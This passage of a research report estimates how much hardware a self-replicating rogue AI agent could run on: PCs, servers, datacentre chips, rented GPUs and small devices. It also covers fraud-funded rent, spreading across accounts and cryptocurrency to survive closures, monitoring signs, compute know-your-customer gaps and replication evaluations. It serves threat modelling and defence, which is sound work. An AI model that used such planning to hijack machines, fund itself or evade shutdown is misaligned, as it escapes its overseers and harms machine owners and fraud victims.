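| 9 billion, 1 token per second | 450 million | 770 million | 1.1 billion | Mostly assumed |
| 30 billion, sparse, 10 tokens per second | 75 million | 150 million | 290 million | Gaming PCs adjusted from Steam; rest assumed |
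| 30 billion, dense at 4 bits, 10 tokens per second | 7 million | 15 million | 32 million | Graphics cards adjusted from Steam; Macs assumed |
| 30 billion, dense at 3 bits, 10 tokens per second | 16 million | 38 million | 80 million | As above, plus 16 GB cards adjusted from Steam |
| 30 billion, dense at 4 bits, 1 token per second | 75 million | 150 million | 290 million | Same machines as for the sparse model |
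| 120 billion, 10 tokens per second | 0.7 million | 1.6 million | 4 million | Assumed |
| 120 billion, 1 token per second | 3 million | 8 million | 20 million | Mostly assumed; large memory adjusted from Steam |

Adding the rows together would count some machines more than once, because a PC that can run the dense 27-billion-parameter model can also run the 9-billion-parameter one. The low and high columns come from setting every input to its lowest or highest value at once. That combination is unlikely, so the true figures are probably closer to the central column than the full range suggests.

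An agent that can copy itself to weakly defended machines could run on about 15 million PCs and Macs if it needs the dense model, or about 150 million if the sparse one is good enough. These are central estimates, and the gap between them is larger than the gap between the low and high estimates for either model. More tests of whether sparse models can do the job would therefore narrow the estimate more than a better survey of graphics cards.

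Better data on Macs would most improve the estimate for the dense model. Macs make up about two thirds of its 15 million hosts, and the Mac count depends entirely on assumptions about how many are in use and how much memory buyers chose. If only 5 percent of Apple-silicon Macs had both 32 GB and a faster chip, the total would fall to about 10 million.

### The 2026 memory shortage

The installed base normally gains memory as new PCs replace old ones. A shortage of memory chips is now slowing that process. AI customers have secured about half of the available production capacity, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). The average price of DRAM, the chips used for main memory, rose 47 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

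IDC's forecasts for PC shipments worsened during 2026. In March, it forecast an 11.3 percent drop in global shipments for the year (iTiger), and Ubrani and Reith (2026) expected shortages to last well into 2027. In July, Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) reported that second-quarter shipments had fallen by 4.9 percent to 68.2 million. The third-quarter drop was 20.1 percent, according to IDC. By December, IDC expected shipments to fall by 13.9 percent in 2026 and another 11.2 percent in 2027, to 227 million PCs. It also expected PC prices to rise by 15.7 percent in 2027 (Gangwar).

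The number of PCs in use may fall more slowly than shipments, because owners can keep their old machines for longer and higher prices give them a reason to. At the average of 241 million shipments a year forecast for 2026 and 2027, a service life of 5.7 years would keep the total at 1.4 billion. The main effect of lower shipments is that the machines in use will be older. If shipments had stayed at the 2025 level, owners would have received about 110 million more new PCs over the two years. If 15 percent of those had come with 32 GB or more, the shortage would remove about 16 million potential hosts for the sparse model, roughly a tenth of the central count.

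The effect on how much memory new PCs have is less certain. iTiger reports that IDC expects some manufacturers to put less memory in new devices, and that the cut will be noticeable in basic PCs. A laptop that ships with 8 GB instead of 16 GB no longer fits any size class in the table. But TechSpot says that manufacturers are concentrating on expensive models and abandoning the cheapest ones, which could raise the average memory in new PCs even while fewer people buy them.

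Gaming graphics cards have also become more expensive, and Judd mentions that Nvidia has apparently cancelled an update to its current RTX 50 series and may delay the next generation. So the number of PCs with 24 GB of VRAM is unlikely to grow quickly in 2027.

IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028, when memory makers open new production lines, and forecasts a 4.0 percent rise in PC shipments that year. That would bring shipments to about 236 million, still 60 million below 2025. TechSpot notes that much of the new memory will go first to AI and server customers, because they are more profitable.

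## Counting servers and datacentre AI chips

Most servers have enough main memory to hold large models but run them slowly because they have no AI chip (a GPU or similar processor built for AI work). A few million others have AI chips and can run even the strongest open-weight models quickly. Fewer than one in twenty servers can run GLM-5.2 quickly.

### Ordinary servers

The estimate assumes that manufacturers ship about 12 million ordinary servers a year and that owners keep them for six years, which puts about 70 million in use, with a reasonable range of 50 to 90 million. It also assumes that 90 percent have at least 32 GB of memory, 65 percent have at least 96 GB and 15 percent have at least 512 GB. None of these inputs is a measurement, so the results are much less certain than the counts of AI chips.

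Servers read memory faster than PCs because their processors have more memory channels. The table gives the maximum writing speed in tokens per second, at 4 bits, for one processor from each of three generations.

| Server memory | Bandwidth | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six channels of DDR4-2666 | 128 GB/s | 9 | 85 | 26 | 6 |
| Eight channels of DDR4-3200 | 205 GB/s | 15 | 137 | 41 | 10 |
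| Twelve channels of DDR5-4800 | 461 GB/s | 34 | 307 | 92 | 23 |

Some of the tested PCs and Macs reached about 60 percent of the ceiling with dense models and a third with sparse ones. If servers do the same, only the newest of the three would run Qwen3.6-27B at 10 tokens per second, but the two newer ones would run Qwen3.5-122B-A10B faster than that. Ordinary servers could therefore be by far the largest group of hosts for models with around 120 billion parameters, which hardly any PCs can run at 10 tokens per second.

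GLM-5.2 needs about 423 GB, so the only single machines that can hold it are servers and a few workstations. Even the newest server in the table would generate only about 8 tokens per second, so ordinary servers count as hosts for this model only under the looser limit of 1 token per second.

These are counts of physical servers, and an intruder seldom gets a whole one. Owners usually divide a server into virtual machines, each with a fixed share of the memory. A virtual machine that runs a small website may have only 4 GB, too little for any of these models, even if the physical server has 512 GB. On an undivided server, databases and other programs may already fill most of the memory.

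### AI chips sold

Epoch AI estimates sales of the main AI chips by model and quarter, using company revenues and analysts' reports. The table shows the totals of these estimates from 2022 to about October 2025. The last column covers chips with at least 53 GB of memory, enough for eight of them to hold GLM-5.2 at 4 bits with a long context.

| Designer | Chips sold | Chips with at least 53 GB |
|---|---|---|
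| Nvidia | 9.5 million | Up to 9.5 million |
| Google | 5.7 million | 0.7 million |
| Amazon | 3.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Huawei | 1.25 million | 1.25 million |
| AMD | 0.8 million | 0.8 million |
| Total | 20.7 million | Up to 14.8 million |

The Nvidia figure in the last column is a maximum because some older A100s have only 40 GB of memory. Google's figure is low because most of the chips it had bought by then had only 16 or 32 GB each.

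Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips delivered, whether or not they have been switched on, and does not subtract retired chips. Most of its uncertainty ranges span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon ones. The data also omit cheaper datacentre cards such as Nvidia's L4 and L40S, which have 24 and 48 GB of memory and can hold Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits, so the totals undercount the chips that can hold models in the 30-billion-parameter class.

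An up-to-date count has to start from computing power, which Epoch AI measures in H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak 8-bit speed with that of an Nvidia H100. According to Epoch AI, companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and about 16 million of them were running. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that world capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the total sold would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026.

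The number of chips has grown more slowly than their total computing power because newer chips are more powerful. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google, equal to 2 million H100s (Epoch AI's *AI chips*). If each new chip equals 2.5 H100s, going from about 18 million H100-equivalents in October 2025 to 50 million would take about 13 million more chips, for a total of roughly 33 million. If a fifth of the computing power is still uninstalled, as it was at the end of 2025, about 29 million chips are running.

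Capacity to run agents has grown even faster than computing power. The 4.6-fold increase in Li's title comes from an index that covers memory and the links between chips as well as computing power.

### What one AI server can hold

At eight chips per server, a common number but not a universal one, 29 million chips make about 3.6 million servers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the DGX H100, a server with eight GPUs, and the NVL72, a rack with 72, among the most common Nvidia configurations. The rack contains 18 trays, each with four GPUs and its own operating system, so counting each tray as a server would give twice as many servers as counting one for every eight chips.

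The next table keeps the 10 percent memory reserve and assumes 100,000 tokens of context.

| Server | Total AI-chip memory | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 8 bits | GLM-5.2, 4 bits | GLM-5.2, 8 bits | GLM-5.2, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Google TPU v6e | 256 GB | Yes | No | No | No |
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eight B200s | 1,440 GB | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
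| Eight B300s | 2,304 GB | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Amazon's larger Ergo model would barely fit on eight H100s at 4 bits, with 26 GB left for context. GLM-5.2 leaves more room, enough for about 22 agents with long contexts on eight H100s and nearly 190 on eight B300s.

For small models, the number of hosts could be closer to the number of chips than to the number of servers, because cloud companies often assign each GPU to a separate virtual machine. Each machine in Palisade's four-country chain had just one GPU. But an agent prepared only for Nvidia GPUs couldn't use the half of chips sold by October 2025 that were Google, Amazon or Huawei designs, because those need different inference software.

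The table below gives the number of physical servers that pass the memory and speed tests.

| Servers and model | Minimum tokens per second | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 9 billion parameters | 10 | 45 million | 67 million | 88 million | Assumed |
| Ordinary, 30 billion, sparse | 10 | 40 million | 63 million | 86 million | Assumed |
| Ordinary, 30 billion, dense | 10 | 12 million | 28 million | 50 million | Assumed |
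| Ordinary, 30 billion, dense | 1 | 40 million | 63 million | 86 million | Assumed |
| Ordinary, 120 billion | 10 | 15 million | 35 million | 59 million | Assumed |
| Ordinary, 120 billion | 1 | 25 million | 46 million | 72 million | Assumed |
| Ordinary, 700 billion | 1 | 4 million | 10 million | 22 million | Assumed |
| With AI chips, up to 120 billion | 10 | 2.6 million | 3.6 million | 4.7 million | Adjusted (Epoch AI) |
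| With AI chips, 700 billion | 10 | 1.8 million | 2.9 million | 4.0 million | Adjusted (Epoch AI) |

The low figures for AI servers include only chips sold by October 2025. The high figures are based on the assumptions that sales have been faster since then and that every chip is running.

### A ten-millionth of the world's chips

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, has prompted an argument that a runaway AI could run on a very large number of servers. If one developer controls about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power and uses it to run a million copies of its model, each copy uses about 0.15 millionths of the world's total. An escaped copy would need only that much.

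AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects a world total of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. A ten-millionth of that is 10 H100s, or slightly more than one eight-GPU server. A ten-millionth of the 50 million expected at the end of 2026 is 5 H100s.

The 15 percent premise is a little high for now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, probably the largest user among AI developers, had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. That was 9 percent of all the computing power sold, or 11 percent of what was running. OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on computing in 2026, which would keep its share at around 10 percent if its capacity also tripled. If a million copies split a 10 percent share equally, each would have a ten-millionth of the total.

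The weaker step is treating an average share as the minimum a copy needs. Batching lets copies in a developer's data center share one set of weights, but a copy running alone needs the whole set. For example, a model with 5 trillion parameters would take up 2,500 GB at 4 bits per parameter, more than eight B300s can hold, however little computing power each copy used in the developer's data center.

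The average can also be too high. In 2025, OpenAI used only about half of its computing power to serve its products, and the rest went to research and training. An escaped copy could also work more slowly than the developer's copies.

The argument holds for hardware if the model is the size of GLM-5.2. About 2.9 million servers could run such a model quickly, and an agent that took over one in a thousand of them would have 2,900 hosts. It would have to find the right servers, though, because ordinary ones outnumber them by more than 20 to one. Whether it could get even one in a thousand depends on who owns the chips, how closely the owners watch them and how busy the chips are.

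### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024 (Epoch AI). Google holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed (Epoch AI, *Who owns the world's compute?*).

The chips are also concentrated in a few places. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) reports that the large data centers Epoch AI tracks held 5.2 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) gives a similar share, about 27 percent, for more than 60 sites in July, though some were still under construction. About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

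This concentration makes a cleanup easier, because five companies could cover most of the world's AI chips by searching their own machines. To clean up hijacked home PCs, defenders would have to reach millions of separate owners.

Ownership is a poor guide to security, however. Epoch AI counts a rented chip as belonging to the cloud company that provides it, not to the customer, who may choose the software, set the passwords and decide when to install updates. The 71 percent therefore includes any badly secured virtual machine at Amazon, even though Amazon's engineers may never look inside it. Anyone who can pay the rent can also use the same chips without breaking in.

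### Monitoring and busy chips

An agent on an AI server leaves signs that a defender could look for. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU activity, new inference processes and network scanning. But their agents moved the weights in several ways and set up each copy with different folders and startup scripts, so a rule that matched one exact pattern would have missed many of the copies.

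A busy chip is harder to hijack without the owner noticing than an idle one. Inference programs such as vLLM normally reserve about 90 percent of a GPU's memory when they start, which leaves no room for a second model. The agent would have to stop the owner's program or wait for it to finish. Owners have good reason to investigate a drop in output, since the eight GPUs in a B300 server cost about $344,000 at Epoch AI's prices.

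Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power if current trends continue, especially for agents that work with long contexts. This suggests that few AI chips stand idle for long, but the forecast covers the whole industry and does not measure how busy particular servers are. A large cloud company can rent out a free GPU within minutes, while a laboratory that bought eight GPUs for one project may leave them idle between experiments.

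### Smaller owners and forgotten machines

The less guarded part of the stock has a rough upper limit. Excluding the five largest owners leaves 29 percent of computing power, and excluding China's 10 percent as well leaves 19. SpaceX's AI division had about 3 percent at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, probably owns more than that. Subtracting both leaves at most about 13 percent, or 470,000 servers if servers are distributed in the same proportions as computing power.

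Many of those servers also have professional operators. Epoch AI lists other specialized cloud companies, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, along with national laboratories, government-backed projects and businesses that buy their own chips, but it has no full breakdown. If universities, small firms and other organizations with little security staff own a third of the 470,000, they have about 150,000 servers. That share is a guess, and smaller owners probably have more of the cheaper cards that the sales data leave out.

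Smuggling also makes Chinese owners hard to assess. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025. These chips may have changed hands several times, so an outside defender would struggle to find out who was running them.

Machines that a cloud customer has set up and forgotten are attractive hosts, because nobody is using them or updating their software. Forgotten machines with AI chips are probably much rarer than forgotten ordinary ones because they cost so much. At the prices Air and colleagues quote, one A100 costs roughly $700 to $1,500 a month and eight H100s cost about $15,000 to $23,000. A small company would soon notice the bill for eight H100s, but a big organization might go months without noticing the bill for a single A100.

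### Servers an agent can reach from the internet

Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, but they don't give a number. Based on the counts above, a rough ceiling is 5 percent, which is about the share of all physical servers that are AI servers. The share among internet-facing servers is probably much lower, because operators tend to keep AI clusters on private networks behind a few login machines.

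An internet scan shows which machines respond and often what software they run, but it usually doesn't reveal what chips they contain. Scans for servers that offer a model to strangers find machines that are likely to have a GPU, but miss those that use one for private work.

If 1 percent of the servers an agent could break into had a suitable GPU, an agent picking targets at random would need about 100 break-ins to find one. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B finished a copy on 16 of the 28 targets it took control of. At that rate, each copy would require about 175 break-ins, or about 1,750 if only 0.1 percent of the servers had a suitable GPU. An agent that could recognize likely AI servers in advance would need far fewer.

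An agent could also run without a GPU. Air and colleagues restrict their method to servers with GPUs, but other inference software runs on ordinary processors. An agent using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 4 bits could in principle run on most ordinary servers, although no one in that experiment tried this. The agent would still need a virtual machine with well over 20 GB of free memory, and many of the virtual machines that run websites have much less.

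## Renting machines instead of hijacking them

An agent with money can rent a suitable machine instead of breaking into one. Cloud companies and online marketplaces rent out AI chips by the hour and let customers choose the chip. Renting takes one order for each working copy of the agent, whereas a hijacker who picked servers at random might need well over a hundred break-ins. Running a model is also a normal use of a rented GPU, so a heavy load doesn't look suspicious.

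If an agent rents its machines, the number of badly secured ones no longer matters, and the limits become money and identity. Someone has to pay the rent for as long as the agent runs, and a provider has to accept the customer's account and keep it open. People who release a worm on purpose can use their own savings and identity papers, but an agent acting alone starts without either.

### Rental prices in late 2026

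The table compares prices per GPU per hour. The medians come from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), which tracks the posted prices of 75 providers. The Amazon prices come from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* and are for machines that customers reserve and pay for in advance. They applied until an update due in October 2026. The marketplace offers come from overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, which collected them on November 14 from Vast.ai and RunPod, where private owners can rent out their machines.

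| GPU | Memory | Median posted price, November 2026 | AWS, before the October update | Cheapest marketplace offer, November 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | – | – | $0.10 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $0.72 | – | $0.40 |
| A100 | 40 or 80 GB | $1.94 | $1.48–2.21 | $1.39 (80 GB) |
| H100 | 80 GB | $3.92 | $4.72–5.19 | $1.99 |
| H200 | 141 GB | $4.61 | $5.97–6.87 | $1.98 |
| B200 | 180 GB | $7.99 | $10.58–12.87 | $5.98 |
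| B300 | 288 GB | $9.32 | $14.04–14.63 | $6.94 |

Gaming cards are by far the cheapest to rent. The RTX 3090 has the 24 GB of memory that Qwen3.6-27B needs at 4 bits. Vast.ai's guide *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026) lists the card's memory bandwidth as 936 GB per second, which is enough to run that model at up to 69 tokens per second.

The cheapest offer is a poor guide to the cost of renting many machines. The lowest H200 price on the marketplaces was $1.98 an hour, but the typical price was $4.61. Prices also differ widely between companies. Sarı found H200s listed at $2.09 an hour from Beam, a small provider, and at $13.78 from Microsoft Azure.

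In May 2026, Air and colleagues put the cost at $1 to $2 an hour for the single A100 that ran Qwen3.6-27B, and at $5 to $8 for the two H100s that ran the 122-billion-parameter model. At the November medians, the same hardware costs $1.94 and $7.84 an hour, near the top of both ranges.

H100 rental prices changed so much during the year that a figure more than a few months old is unsafe to use in an estimate. The hourly price on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). In early September, the rate on the trading platform Ornn was $3.28, up 22 percent in a month (정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026)). By mid-October, customers were paying $2.74 on one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at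 $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). Advertised prices can therefore overstate the real cost by more than a quarter. More recently, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.

Customers pay much less for machines that the provider can take back at any time. Sarı puts the typical discount at 46 percent for the group of GPUs that includes the A100 and H100. Losing the machine would stop the agent and erase its context memory. The agent could resume only if it had saved its notes elsewhere and another copy or a person could restart it.

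### A month's budget

At $1 to $2 an hour, renting one A100 for a month (about 730 hours) costs $730 to $1,460, and renting a thousand costs $730,000 to $1.46 million. Batching lets several agents share a GPU, which lowers the cost per agent.

The next table uses typical marketplace prices from November 14, except for the A100, where it uses the single price RunPod listed. It assumes 4-bit weights and 100,000 tokens of context per agent.

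| Rented hardware | Model | Price per hour | Cost per month | Agents | Monthly cost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 3090 | Qwen3.6-27B | $0.20 | $143 | 1 | $143 |
| One RTX 5090 | Qwen3.6-27B | $0.67 | $488 | 2 | $244 |
| One 80 GB A100 | Qwen3.6-27B | $1.39 | $1,015 | 8 | $127 |
| Eight H100s | GLM-5.2 | $22.69 | $16,600 | 22 | $750 |

A thousand A100s at this price would cost about $1 million a month and hold 8,000 agents. An old gaming card costs only slightly more per agent than a shared A100, and the initial rent is lower. Renting an RTX 3090 for one agent costs less than $5 a day. An agent that needs GLM-5.2 must pay about $545 a day to run even one copy, though 21 more would fit in the servers' memory at no extra rent.

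These sums leave out storage and other charges. They also assume that the 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B is good enough.

### METR's revenue argument

METR, a research organization that tests what AI agents can do, argued in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) that rogue agents, which no person or company controls, could earn enough to keep adding chips and could obtain those chips without any legal standing of their own. As an example of possible income, it gave 5 percent of the money lost to business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals use or imitate a company's email accounts to get employees to send them money.

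Puri puts the losses from this fraud at $2.9 billion in 2023, so 5 percent is $145 million a year. Renting an A100 at the November median price costs about $17,000 a year. At that price, $145 million is enough to rent about 8,500 A100s, which could host 68,000 agents running Qwen3.6-27B. The same amount could instead pay for about 530 eight-GPU H100 servers, which could host nearly 12,000 agents running GLM-5.2.

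The calculation treats victims' losses as the agents' income, which overstates that income because banks recover some stolen money and the people who help move the rest take a share. The agents would also compete with experienced criminals who can run the same models.

Puri's finding that small models could run such a campaign cheaply covers only the correspondence, in this case emails to about 1,000 employees. It assumes that the attacker already has access to the corporate email accounts, and it does not address how the attacker would get that access or collect the money.

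The $145 million is therefore more useful for estimating how many chips a very successful criminal operation could pay for than for forecasting what agents would earn. An agent could survive on far less. A tenth of a percent of the same losses, $2.9 million a year, would still rent about 170 A100s.

### Thin profits and frozen accounts

Honest work would attract less attention than fraud, but it might not be profitable. Any company can rent the same cards, run the same open-weight model and sell the same services, and it can reassure customers with a bank account and a contract. This competition pushes prices down toward the cost of the computing, and an agent that has to hide has higher costs and fewer customers than its competitors.

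Fraud escapes that competition, but it gives banks and police a reason to freeze the proceeds. If an agent spends everything it keeps on rent, the number of machines grows only when:

income per machine × share of income kept > rent per machine

At the median rental price in November, an A100 costs $1,416 a month. If the agent loses half its income to frozen accounts and reversed payments, each A100 has to bring in more than $2,832 a month before the agent can rent another.

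Closing an account is also faster than cleaning up hijacked machines, because a cloud company can switch off every machine under the account at once without knowing what software is on them.

An agent could divide its machines among many accounts and providers, so that each account closure removes only a few. It could also avoid banks by using cryptocurrency, since no bank can freeze coins in a wallet to which only the agent has the key. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is almost the same as acquiring resources, because it is so easy to exchange for goods and services, and that acquiring it is a stepping stone to self-replication.

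Both replies have drawbacks. Every extra account gives a provider another chance to notice something odd, and exchanges can freeze coins that pass through them. The replies are persuasive reasons to think a complete shutdown would be hard, but weaker reasons to expect rapid growth, which needs large payments to go through month after month.

### Competition for scarce chips

A renter with enough money may still find no GPUs available. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026, GPUs of every type were sold out for on-demand rental (hourly, without a contract). When it looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

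Most GPU rental is under directly negotiated contracts of six months or more. In 2026, large and specialized cloud companies could choose their customers and ask for more money in advance. A rogue agent has no legal identity, so it would find it hard to sign such a contract without a person or company to front for it. That leaves short-term rental, which SemiAnalysis says is often whatever capacity remains. Providers rarely adjust their on-demand prices, so in a shortage they tend to run out of machines instead of selling to the highest bidder.

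Gaming cards were easier to find. On November 5, Sarı confirmed that 57 percent of RTX 4090 listings were available, compared with 30 percent for the H100 and 15 percent for the B200. These are percentages of catalog entries, some of unknown status, not of physical cards. Still, they suggest that scarcity restricts agents that need the largest models much more than agents that fit on one gaming card. The oversupply that The Information reports would ease the shortage for both.

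### Shutting agents out of the chip supply

Researchers who doubt the threat argue that it is easier to block payments for computing than to stop the crimes that fund them. An operation big enough to matter would have to deceive cloud companies, banks and police for months, and would become easier to notice as it grew. Meanwhile, AI companies with far more chips would keep improving their own models.

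Those who take the threat more seriously concede much of this. They don't expect rogue agents to obtain as much as 5 percent of the world's GPUs, and they think access to new chips would get harder over time. But they argue that agents about as capable as people could be very difficult to eliminate. Suitable chips are already spread around the world, many of them untracked gaming cards, and a country with looser rules could undo the work of stricter ones.

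The arithmetic supports both positions. Renting 1.45 million chips, or 5 percent of the roughly 29 million AI chips now running, would cost about $50 billion a year at the median H100 price. That is 17 times all the losses from business email compromise in 2023. But METR's $145 million would rent the equivalent of only 0.03 percent of the chips now running, and a campaign that kept agents out of 99.9 percent of the supply would still leave them 29,000 chips.

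Controls could therefore limit the size of a rogue population long before they could eliminate it. An estimate of rented hosts should therefore start from the agent's budget and divide it by the rent, because counting every chip offered for rent would give a much larger number than any plausible agent could pay for.

### What providers check

Sign-up checks vary with the provider and the size of the order. The AI Security Institute built a simulated AWS registration for its tests, with verification by email and text message. The marketplace Vast.ai requires a deposit of at least $5 by credit card or cryptocurrency, according to a competitor's price comparison, Thunder Compute's *Vast.ai GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). Checks like these confirm that a customer can receive a message and pay, but not who the customer is or whether it is a person.

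"Know your customer" rules require banks to verify their clients' identities to guard against money laundering and terrorist financing. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a version for American cloud companies with foreign customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still describes such checks for cloud computing as a proposal. It recommends that governments require the largest providers to verify customers, record their usage, report suspicious activity and refuse large amounts of computing to anyone unverified. An analyst should check the law of the country concerned before assuming that a provider must verify its customers in late 2026.

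Even a binding rule of this kind might miss most agents on rented machines. The proposal applies to customers above a set amount of computing power, because it aims to control who can train frontier models. Training one takes thousands of chips, while a self-copying agent needs one GPU, and even GLM-5.2 runs on eight H100s. A threshold set for training would exempt both. The proposal also names large providers such as AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and a rule limited to companies of that size would not cover a marketplace of private owners.

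A lower threshold would catch more agents, but it would also require students, small companies and hobbyists to prove their identity before renting a single card. Keeping verified details for every customer might help more than turning away people who can't prove their identity, because investigators who found one rogue agent could trace its account and look for others opened in the same name.

None of this would do much to stop someone who deliberately releases a worm and has genuine identity documents, but it would make that person easier to identify afterward.

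### Tests of whether agents can obtain computing power

In 2023, models could already do some of the work of renting and setting up a machine. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes METR tests from that year in which GPT-4 and Claude navigated websites to acquire computing resources and set up basic inference servers. They also persuaded people to solve the puzzles that websites use to block bots.

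In the *RepliBench* tests of 2025, models could order servers and pay in cryptocurrency but failed the identity check. The AI Security Institute took this as a sign that models would need human help to use the traditional financial system, although they had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. The institute expected models to do substantially better on the identity check because image generation had advanced since the tests. The failure is therefore weak evidence about models released in late 2026.

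The scores may also have understated what the models could do. Some models noticed that the environment was a simulation and refused the task, and others skipped steps that seemed unethical. Air and colleagues cite a later report from the institute in which measured replication ability rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

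Renting a server takes minutes, but to keep it, an agent would have to earn money and replace closed accounts for weeks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It estimates that autonomous replication would require the ability to complete tasks that take weeks. Air and colleagues cite a doubling time of roughly four months for the length of tasks that agents can complete. At that pace, task length would reach about 37 hours in December 2026 and pass 80 hours, or two working weeks, in spring 2027. The projection covers only software tasks with a 50 percent success rate, and an agent that must pay rent every day would need to be considerably more reliable.

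## Counting phones, TV boxes and other small devices

Phones, televisions, cameras and sensors outnumber PCs by about 20 to one, but very few have enough memory to hold a useful model. Several small devices can split one between them, though it then runs very slowly. In October 2026, two researchers at Anthropic tested this approach on a group of cheap TV boxes.

### Devices by memory

The estimate assumes that about 22 billion connected devices other than phones, PCs and servers are in use. The phone count, like the PC count, multiplies yearly shipments by years of use. Shipments of 1.25 billion phones a year and four and a half years of use give about 5.6 billion phones. Every number in the table is an assumption, and the split between device classes is less certain than the total.

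| Class | Typical memory | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors, meters, smart bulbs and plugs | Kilobytes to a few megabytes | 15 billion |
| Home routers | 64–512 MB | 1.2 billion |
| Cameras, doorbells and video recorders | 64 MB–1 GB | 1.5 billion |
| Speakers, watches, printers and appliances | A few megabytes to 2 GB | 2 billion |
| Smart TVs and TV boxes | 1–4 GB | 1.6 billion |
| Tablets | 3–16 GB | 0.7 billion |
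| Phones | Mostly 4–16 GB | 5.6 billion |

Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model in the earlier counts, needs 7.8 GB of memory at 4 bits with a long context. No device in the first five rows has that much, and those rows make up 77 percent of the devices.

Sellers often advertise a TV box with two figures, such as 4 GB of memory and 32 GB of storage. An analyst who mistook the storage figure for memory would wrongly conclude that a $55 box can hold a 27-billion-parameter model.

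### Phones and tablets

A phone's operating system and open apps can easily take up 4 GB of memory, so a phone with 8 GB can't hold Qwen3.5-9B with a long context, and a phone with 12 GB barely can. If 12 percent of phones and 10 percent of tablets have at least 12 GB, about 740 million devices could hold the model, with a plausible range of about 330 million to 1.3 billion.

A recent high-end phone can read about 68 GB per second from memory, which allows up to 15 tokens per second with this model. At 60 percent of that maximum, it would generate about 9 tokens per second, just under the main cutoff of 10. Most of these phones therefore count only under the lower cutoff of 1 token per second, where adding them to the 770 million PCs and Macs would nearly double the total.

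Phones are much worse hosts than that figure suggests. A phone running a model at full speed might use 5 to 8 watts, which would drain a typical battery in two and a half to four hours. Writing 30,000 tokens would take nearly an hour and use at least a quarter of the battery, and the phone would get hot. Phones also keep apps separate from each other and shut down background apps that use too much memory. An agent could wait until the owner plugs the phone in at night, but it would still have to get around those restrictions.

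Hardly any phones can hold a model with 30 billion parameters. The 4-bit weights of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B alone need more memory than a 16 GB phone has.

### A small model on a 4 GB board

Devices with less memory can run smaller models. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tested one on a single-board computer with 4 GB of memory that was already controlling part of a house. Saxton installed Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, which takes up 768 MB at 4 bits, and let it use three processor cores.

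The model processed input at about 37 tokens per second and generated output at about 13. Its memory use peaked at about 1.3 GB, and the board kept doing its normal job. Judged on speed alone, the board is a good host.

Saxton then gave the model six prompts and scored the answers on eight checks, of which the model passed six. It followed three rules about how to word its answers and correctly turned "about a third" into a brightness of 33. The prompt listed three devices the model could control and told it to refuse requests for any others, but when Saxton asked for the garage light, which was not listed, the model produced a command to switch it on. It also wrapped some commands in formatting the prompt had ruled out.

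Six prompts on one evening are a very small test, and Saxton didn't connect the commands to any real device. Still, an agent that issues commands for things that don't exist would have trouble setting up software on an unfamiliar machine, which takes many correct steps in a row. The 4-billion-parameter version of the same model might have done better, but it needed about 3.6 GB and the board had only 3 GB free.

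### Anthropic's three tests

A group of devices can hold a model that is too large for any one of them. Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether an AI agent could run on internet-of-things (IoT) devices (everyday products with a network connection). They work in Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They concluded that small models may within months be able to copy themselves across such devices.

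That conclusion draws on separate tests, which used different models and different hardware.

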